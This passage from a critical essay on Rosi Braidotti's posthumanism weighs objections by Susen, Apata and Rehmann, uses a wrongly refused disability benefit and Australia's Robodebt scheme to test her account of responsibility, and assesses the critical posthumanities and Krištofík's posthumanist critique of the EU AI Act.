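Braidotti makes the same objection to the sociologist Nikolas Rose, the primatologist Frans de Waal and the media theorist Manuel Castells as she does to Verbeek. She calls their approach "analytically post-humanist, but normatively neo-humanist". Her example is the advice to monitor one's own health with apps and take moral responsibility for one's genes and habits. People who give such advice recognise that technology is part of the self, but they leave the individual to cope alone and do not ask who can afford to be healthy.

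The example shows a political omission but not the incoherence Braidotti alleges. A claim about what people are made of does not settle how to treat them, and a humanist could condemn the same advice by appealing to a universal right to health care. Braidotti relies on solidarity and social justice when she judges the posthuman condition, so her position is closer to this group's than she admits.

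### Who are "we"?

The sentence Braidotti repeats most often is "We are in this together but we are not one and the same". Susen finds its "we" vague and presumptuous. It is vague because Braidotti doesn't make clear whether it covers all living beings or only some. If it includes seeds, rivers and software, the word "subject" applies to nearly everything and is no longer useful. If it means human beings, it is presumptuous to announce that all of them are becoming posthuman and leaving anthropocentrism behind. Susen adds that class, gender, ethnicity and age, the same divisions Braidotti insists on, affect how far anyone has moved in that direction.

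Her best reply is that "we" refers to something people have yet to make, so using it does not presume that everyone has already changed. In 2017, Braidotti said this togetherness "is not given, it has to be constructed". In *Ecocene*, she calls appeals to a common humanity misleading "except as aspirational goals", and argues that solidarity does not depend on sameness. Following Deleuze, she speaks of a "missing people", a collective that will exist only if its members form it.

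The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because Braidotti uses "we" for at least two groups. Sometimes it means every inhabitant of the Earth, as when she writes that all living entities share one planetary home. Elsewhere it means people who have committed to a common project. A bat shares our exposure to a warming climate and so belongs with us in the first group, but it cannot join the second, because an alliance needs members who can make and keep agreements. Her texts allow for this distinction, and drawing it would not weaken her position.

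Some people may not want to join this "we". Braidotti told Harvard GSD that women, colonised people and the descendants of slaves sometimes ask why they should care about this crisis when they "were never considered fully human". She respects the position and supports it politically, but says that most of her work has gone into building bridges. She gives these critics a fuller answer in her Covid essays, where she argues that Europeans are only now discovering a fear of extinction, while many Indigenous peoples have already lived through epidemics, dispossession and the ruin of their land. On this view, Europeans should be learning from how those peoples survived.

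That is also her strongest answer to Apata, who objects that her critique of Europe is itself European and is framed in universal terms. Apata compares her "we" to a Noah's ark that claims to take everyone aboard but leaves out many people in the global South, and asks what Western feminists have to say to women there. An idea's European origin doesn't make it false, and Braidotti tells her readers to start "learning from the South". But she tends to discuss Southern thought in general terms. In *Ecocene* she groups Indigenous cosmologies with Asian and African philosophies in a single sentence and says that they tend to see nature and culture as continuous, without distinguishing among the hundreds of traditions this covers. Apata's complaint would lose much of its force if Braidotti discussed where some of these traditions conflict with her views or with each other.

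### What remains distinctively human

Susen also suspects that Braidotti has hidden an essence in her supposedly open-ended subject. She describes the subject as changeable, multiple and above all relational, and these look like fixed features of being human. Braidotti does rely on an essence, but she does so openly, calling the desire to go on living the "innermost essence" of all living entities. She can hold that everything alive has something in common and still reject a *human* nature that sets people apart.

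This answer leads to Susen's more serious objection. Susen lists language, self-awareness, morality and reason among the features that distinguish humans, and argues that any defensible account of moral agency needs a grasp of distinctively human faculties. Otherwise, people, animals and machines would all appear to have the same moral standing as agents. Braidotti would reply that beings share a capacity to affect one another but have it in different degrees and forms.

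However, degrees of that capacity are the wrong measure of responsibility. A virus can affect the whole world, but it isn't responsible for the harm it causes. Braidotti blurs this point when she writes that Covid "is as discriminatory as most humans". The pandemic did harm poor people more, but because of how humans had arranged housing, work and health care. In the Tanner Lectures, she locates the ethical core of subjects in their "relational capacity" and not in their "moral intentionality". Intentions are not all that matters, but the subjects that others can sensibly hold to account are those that can understand a reason and act on it. Some animals may have a little of this ability, and future machines may have more. Her theory could include it as one capacity among others, if she gave it a special role in responsibility.

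Susen also doubts that humanism and anti-humanism can be combined at all. Humanists generally believe that humans have distinctive traits, while anti-humanists treat that belief as an illusion, and Susen cannot see how posthumanism could keep both. It could not keep both claims, but Braidotti mostly wants to keep humanist *values*, such as equality and freedom, and drop the ranking of species. One can oppose torture without believing that humans are the only creatures that matter. She still needs to explain why equality should hold, since consisting of one matter doesn't make all beings equal in worth.

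Apata thinks Braidotti's explanation is older than she acknowledges. In *Posthuman Knowledge*, Braidotti writes that people who injure others injure themselves at the same time, and Apata reads this as the Golden Rule, a humanist maxim found in almost every culture. The two ideas are only partly alike. The Golden Rule tells people how to act and asks them to imagine changing places, while Braidotti, like Spinoza, makes a claim about consequences, that cruelty damages the cruel person's own capacity to relate to others. Her claim extends more easily to a forest, because nobody can change places with one. It is also easier to refute, because some cruel people appear to do well.

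In *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand* (2026), published in the Marxist journal *Historical Materialism*, Jan Rehmann sharply attacks posthumanism. Rehmann traces an anti-humanist line from the philosopher Louis Althusser through Deleuze, Foucault and the early Judith Butler to Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who ascribes agency to matter. Rehmann argues that erasing what is specific to humans absolves them of responsibility and paralyses human action just when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism" threaten everyone.

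Rehmann's abstract uses Barad as its example of posthumanism and does not name Braidotti, so its criticism does not automatically apply to her. It is reasonable to ask whether it does, because Deleuze and Foucault were her teachers. But she defends the subject against Latour, shares the hostility to transhumanism, and writes of a collective responsibility towards vulnerable people, other species and the planet. Rehmann's point about specificity is the one that could apply to her, for the reason the virus illustrates.

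### A wrongly refused benefit

A small example, not taken from Braidotti, tests this. An automated system refuses a man's application for a disability benefit because it has matched his name to another person's earnings. A contractor built the software, an official approved it, and a minister had demanded fewer payments. The caseworker who might have caught the mistake had four minutes for each file.

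Braidotti's method is cartography, her term for an account of the power relations in which people find themselves. A cartography would stop the agency from blaming the caseworker alone. It would also apply her critique of "Man" by raising the question of which claimants the designers had treated as normal. Perhaps they assumed that claimants would have one steady job and a name spelled the same way in every database.

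Everything on the map contributed to the refusal, including the software, but the map does not yet show who must answer to the claimant. The software cannot pay him what he is owed or be dismissed. Finding out who must answer means asking who had the authority to decide, who could have known about the error, and who can put it right. These are old questions from law and ordinary morality. The agency clearly has to answer, since it had the duty to assess the claim, and the minister and the contractor may have to as well. Without these questions, the agency could use the idea of a distributed subject as an excuse, blaming the system so that no one in particular has to answer.

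Braidotti says her non-unitary subject is "all the more ethically accountable", but by accountability she mostly means that thinkers should give an honest account of their own position. The claimant needs other people to account for what they did to him. He also needs some of the rules and procedures that she assigns to mere morality, such as written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

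The law offers Braidotti some support. A government agency is already a subject that consists of many people, files and machines, so responsibility has never belonged only to single individuals. But agencies are answerable because legislators gave them duties, budgets and officers who can appear in court, not simply because they have many parts.

Affirmative ethics has more to offer the claimant than the distributed subject. If he finds others with the same letter, a private humiliation becomes evidence of a fault, and together they can demand a remedy. Something like this happened in Australia, where the government's "Robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to bill welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. People who had been billed collected their stories online under #NotMyDebt. A royal commission later traced the failure through ministers, departments and the calculation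 itself. In a sealed chapter of its 2023 report, the commission referred individuals for possible civil or criminal action.

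## The critical posthumanities as a way of making knowledge

The Robodebt commission could cross the boundaries between fields because a government had ordered it to. University departments seldom work this way, but Braidotti wants scholars to do so routinely. She calls the result the critical posthumanities, fields that cross disciplines and treat non-humans as both objects of study and partners in research. She insists that such fields are "already here", and she mainly proposes steering them away from profit and towards people and things that universities have ignored.

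### Two generations of "studies"

The older humanities divided their material by discipline and often by country, a habit that the sociologist Ulrich Beck called "methodological nationalism". Women's studies, race studies, postcolonial studies and the rest of the first generation began with the people the disciplines had left out, and borrowed whatever methods they needed. Braidotti describes the campaign for these people's rights as only a starting point. The larger result was a change in the norm. Historians of housework (an example that is not hers) added women to economic history, and also showed that economists had defined "work" largely as what people were paid for.

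A second generation took up non-human subjects. It includes animal studies, plant studies, ocean studies and ecocriticism, which examines how literature treats the natural world. Media studies also expanded from film and television to games, software and algorithms. In 2020, Braidotti dated this generation to the previous fifteen years and said it inherited the earlier fields' commitment to social justice. She also includes a grimmer group that studies security, trauma, suicide and extinction.

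The dating of the generations is rough. Ecocritics founded their own association in 1992, and science and technology studies, which Braidotti places in the first generation, was writing about microbes and laboratory instruments in the 1980s. The generations make more sense as two questions than as two periods: who gets left out of "the human", and what happens to everything that isn't human at all.

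### The environmental and digital humanities

Braidotti calls the environmental and digital humanities the "two pillars" of the posthumanities. They match the two sides of the convergence, since the environmental humanities study the damaged living world and the digital humanities study the technology now present throughout social life. During the pandemic, Braidotti wrote that "all the contemporary humanities are digital humanities", since teaching had moved online, and regretted that they were not all environmental humanities too.

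The digital humanities, one pillar of the critical posthumanities, are an awkward fit for Braidotti's project. Many practitioners trace the field to Roberto Busa, a Jesuit who persuaded IBM in 1949 to help him index the works of Thomas Aquinas. Much of the field still uses computers to search and count human texts, and Braidotti notes that most applications are archives, concordances and similar resources. Busa's index involved a machine, but its purpose was to help people read a human author. The environmental humanities come closer to what Braidotti wants because they also study things that people did not write, such as rivers.

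### What counts as posthuman knowledge

Braidotti sets out criteria that would exclude a good deal of this work. Researchers should study non-human things, such as data sets, forests, fungi or dust. Their methods should cross disciplines, and they should stop enforcing the boundaries between them. The most demanding criterion is that animals, plants, the planet and technical systems must count as "serious agents and co-constructors of transversal thinking and knowing". "Transversal", a term she takes from Guattari, describes connections that cut across established categories and ranks.

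Braidotti admits that treating non-humans as "knowledge collaborators" is very different from accepting that species depend on one another. She denies that treating them this way puts everything on one level, since organisms differ in intelligence and ability.

Elephant seals, which are not Braidotti's example, show how far animals can be considered collaborators in research. Oceanographers glue sensors to the seals' heads to record temperature and salinity under Antarctic ice, where ships cannot easily go. The seals affect the findings because they choose where to dive. They are collaborators in the sense that the research would fail without them, but they don't know they are part of a study and cannot object if the oceanographers misinterpret the data.

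Machines are now a better example than seals of nonhumans that contribute to knowledge. In *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences* (2019), Braidotti and Matthew Fuller, a media theorist at Goldsmiths in London, treat machine learning as an emblem of the posthuman condition. They argue that such systems can generate something new from their training, and that their form of rationality is "not pre-delimited to that established by humans". This claim has held up well, because AI systems now produce scientific and mathematical results that experts had not found. Braidotti and Fuller also point to research showing that the same systems can learn and repeat racist patterns. A machine's contributions therefore still need checking, as a human colleague's do, and for now people decide which to accept.

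### Major and minor science

Research that crosses disciplines isn't necessarily humane. Braidotti and Fuller use the example of war, where armies have also gone "post-disciplinary". A 1999 Chinese military research document described "unrestricted warfare", which mixes finance, media, drugs, law and ecology with ordinary combat, and the Russian general Valery Gerasimov described something similar in 2013. Braidotti therefore needs a way to distinguish the research she favours from other boundary-crossing work, and she takes it from Deleuze and Guattari.

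Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari contrasted "royal" or major science, which serves the state and looks for general laws, with "nomad" or minor science, which works from the material at hand. One of their examples is the building of Gothic cathedrals, where journeymen worked out how to cut the stones on site until architects with paper plans took control of the work.

Braidotti finds both major and minor science in each of her pillars. In the environmental humanities, major science includes research shaped by corporate ideas of sustainability, which she says spread through subjects from comparative literature to geology. She counts ecofeminism, activist art and Indigenous philosophies as minor science. In the digital humanities, she contrasts large archives, and the commercial platforms that developed alongside them, with the work of artists, activists, citizen journalists and citizen scientists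 (members of the public who collect or analyse data).

Susen finds it surprising that a critic of binaries should rely on one that, in his view, sets a "demonized caricature" of mainstream research against a "romanticized ideal" of grassroots research. Braidotti denies that the relation is binary and describes "constant negotiations and contestations". That alone wouldn't answer him, since opponents also negotiate. Her aside that minority-driven digital work includes "a sizable right-wing political component" is a better reply, because it shows that she evidently doesn't think everything at the margins is good. But in that case, calling research "minor" isn't enough to establish whether it deserves support, and Braidotti has to decide that on the basis of her ethics.

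Susen's charge of caricature has some force when Braidotti classifies whole fields by their names. She lists "energy humanities" among the "more crass variations" of environmental work, as if it were a service to the power industry. But Imre Szeman and Dominic Boyer, two of the people most associated with the label, criticize societies built on oil.

Actual projects also move between minor and major science. In the 2010s the sociologist Jennifer Gabrys, whose work Braidotti and Fuller cite, ran Citizen Sense with people living near gas wells in Pennsylvania. Residents measured air pollution with monitors at their homes and took the readings to regulators. The project began as minor science in Braidotti's sense, because people without official standing were studying their own air. But to get a regulator to act, they needed readings that compared well with those from official instruments. A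 theory that treats the standards of major science mainly as tools of power leaves out their usefulness to these residents.

### What researchers have done with the programme

*Posthuman Convergences*, the 2025 volume that Braidotti co-edited, aims to show how to do posthuman research. Its contributors come from marine biology, computer science, law and nursing as well as the humanities, according to the publisher's description, reproduced by the research project AI Forensics. Most earlier applications of posthumanism stayed within the humanities.

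Braidotti's co-editor Goda Klumbytė and Claude Draude, who leads AI Forensics, wrote the chapter on "New Materialist Informatics". New materialism is a family of theories, Braidotti's among them, that treat matter as active. Their earlier study with Alex Taylor, from 2022, illustrates how such theory can enter computing. They ran speculative design workshops in which participants used feminist concepts to think about machine-learning systems. One was "situated knowledges", Donna Haraway's idea that everyone knows things from a particular position. Another was "figuration", an image to think with, as the posthuman is for Braidotti. The designers of a hiring algorithm might use situated knowledges to ask whose idea of a good career its training data reflect. The team reported that the concepts could work as design tools but needed open-ended room for experiment. This is believable, and it makes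 the concepts harder to use at a company with a deadline.

Educators have also taken an interest. Marguerite Koole reviewed *Posthuman Knowledge* for the journal *Postdigital Science and Education* in 2020. Braidotti advises teachers to bring animals, natural things and technical systems into education and to make universities less hierarchical, since badly paid temporary staff do much of the teaching there. *Reading and Equity in Teacher Education* (2025), a study built around a professional learning programme, adopts a critical posthumanist orientation and uses Braidotti's phrase "multi-layered posthuman predicament". In practice, it treated critical reading as close attention to power and knowledge and their effects. Teachers could do much of that with older theories of critical literacy, so although the study shows posthumanism's influence, it is weaker evidence that teachers need the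 theory.

### Krištofík on the EU AI Act

The most ambitious application so far is in law. In August 2026 Andrej Krištofík of Masaryk University in Czechia published *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that the European Union's AI Act defeats its own aims by putting the human at the centre.

The Act's first article promises "human-centric" AI without defining it. Krištofík therefore turns to the expert group that advised the European Commission, whose guidelines give human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status" and mention other living things as part of the "human ecosystem". He objects that this sets people against machines from the outset, and traces three failures to it:

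- The Act relies on human oversight, but people often cannot understand or control an opaque machine-learning system well enough to oversee it.
- Nature matters mainly as support for human life, and environmental protection entered the Act's statement of purpose late.
- "The human" turns out to be a self-reliant individual with a job and property, so the law may overlook people who don't fit. Krištofík borrows a comparison from John Williams's work on autonomous weapons, where talk of "meaningful human control" leaves out those living under the drones.

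Krištofík's alternative combines Braidotti's ideas with those of Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information who sat on the expert group and later called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". Floridi describes the world as an "infosphere" in which everything that carries information has some inherent value. Braidotti contributes the critique of "Man" and the idea of a subject made of relations. Krištofík traces both thinkers' ideas to Spinoza and calls the combination "ontocentric", meaning that it starts from everything that exists.

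Applying this to the Act would spread oversight across a network. Developers would have to be transparent, monitoring would continue after a system's release, and explanations would help everyone affected by the system take part in governing it. Environmental effects would be assessed from the start.

These are sensible proposals, but several are already in the Act. It requires developers of high-risk systems to give users information and to keep monitoring the systems once they are on the market. Krištofík overstates the Act's oversight requirement by calling it "absolute", since it covers only those systems and ties the measures to the risk and the context. The environmental proposal would add more to the Act, but EU law has required environmental assessments of large building projects since 1985 without granting equal value to everything that carries information.

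There is also little evidence that the Act defeats its aims. Krištofík cites a study of AI in courts by Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, and reads it as showing that accountability improves when judges treat the system as part of legal reasoning rather than as an outside tool. The study covers only one setting, and a stronger case would compare how many errors a named official catches with how many networked oversight catches. Until someone does this, there is good reason to worry about his suggestion that regulators drop the assumption that humans must always be in control. The man wrongly refused his disability benefit needed a particular person with the power to reverse the decision, and a network can easily lack such a person.

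### Disciplines and the market

Susen doubts that scholars are leaving their disciplines at all. Hiring, teaching and performance reviews are still organized by discipline, and he thinks large problems such as climate change have strengthened the disciplines. He adds that hardly anyone today defends the "disciplinary purity" Braidotti attacks, and that most of her own writing is philosophy and sociology.

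He is right about the present state of universities, though a little unfair to his target. Braidotti and Fuller report a drift away from disciplines, but in the same sentence they describe "grand challenge" research that puts disciplines side by side without changing them. Braidotti also says that the environmental humanities, with their own journals and funding, now work much like an established discipline. Biochemistry developed in roughly the same way, which suggests that successful work across disciplines creates new ones. Her claim is more convincing as advice than as a description of a trend.

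Susen also asks how the posthumanities can criticise the market while serving it. Universities now press researchers to find partners in business and elsewhere, and Braidotti had herself conceded that the new fields are "resonating with the mainstream developments of advanced capitalism". But she argues that "saturation by capital does not exhaust the potential" of a field. That is true of most scholarship, since people can criticise whoever pays them. For a particular project, it would be more useful to know whether the researchers may publish a result that the sponsor dislikes, such as a finding that a company's sustainability plan doesn't work.

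University managers pose a less obvious danger. Braidotti says the humanities face no crisis of ideas or research energy, but according to the publisher's description of *Posthuman Convergences*, departments are closing or shrinking drastically. A dean who wants to merge philosophy, languages and history into one cheaper unit could cite her criticism of disciplinary borders in support. She would certainly oppose this, as she objects to universities run like businesses. Even so, a department with a name, a budget and permanent staff is harder to abolish than a transversal assemblage.

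### What would count as success

Susen complains that Braidotti fails to support her ideas with "solid empirical evidence". Braidotti does offer some, calling the growth of the new fields "empirically verifiable" and listing dozens of them. But journals and research centres show only that a field exists. They don't establish what gives a posthuman knower "scientific credibility", a question she raises in the abstract of *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities* (Braidotti, 2018).

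To show that the critical posthumanities contribute something of their own, researchers would need a finding that others can check, that an ordinary interdisciplinary team had missed, and that depended on treating non-humans as participants in knowledge. Good work on the environment and injustice isn't enough, because scholars were already doing it without Braidotti's framework. Rob Nixon, a literary scholar she praises, combined postcolonial and environmental studies in his 2011 book on "slow violence", two years before *The Posthuman* appeared. The book described environmental harm that builds up gradually, mostly affects poor people, and attracts little attention.

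The zoologist Thelma Rowell set a precedent of sorts. After years of studying monkeys and apes, she watched sheep with the same patience, and expected their social life to be just as complicated. She put out one more feeding bowl than she had sheep, so that a sheep pushed away from its food could go to another bowl and any remaining conflict could not be explained by a shortage of bowls. Her observations challenged the view of sheep as dull followers. Her generous assumption about sheep changed the experiment and what she could learn from it, which is close to what Braidotti hopes for. However, Rowell did this within zoology and did not need a theory of the posthuman.

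A more direct test is possible in Klumbytė and Draude's field. Researchers could ask several teams of designers to examine the same hiring system, some using posthumanist concepts and others using a standard fairness checklist and advice from a sociologist. Reviewers who didn't know which method each team had used would then judge the faults it found. If the posthumanist teams regularly caught serious problems that the others missed, such as a harm to people who never appear in the data, Braidotti would have evidence that the concepts help designers find faults, which a list of new fields can't provide.
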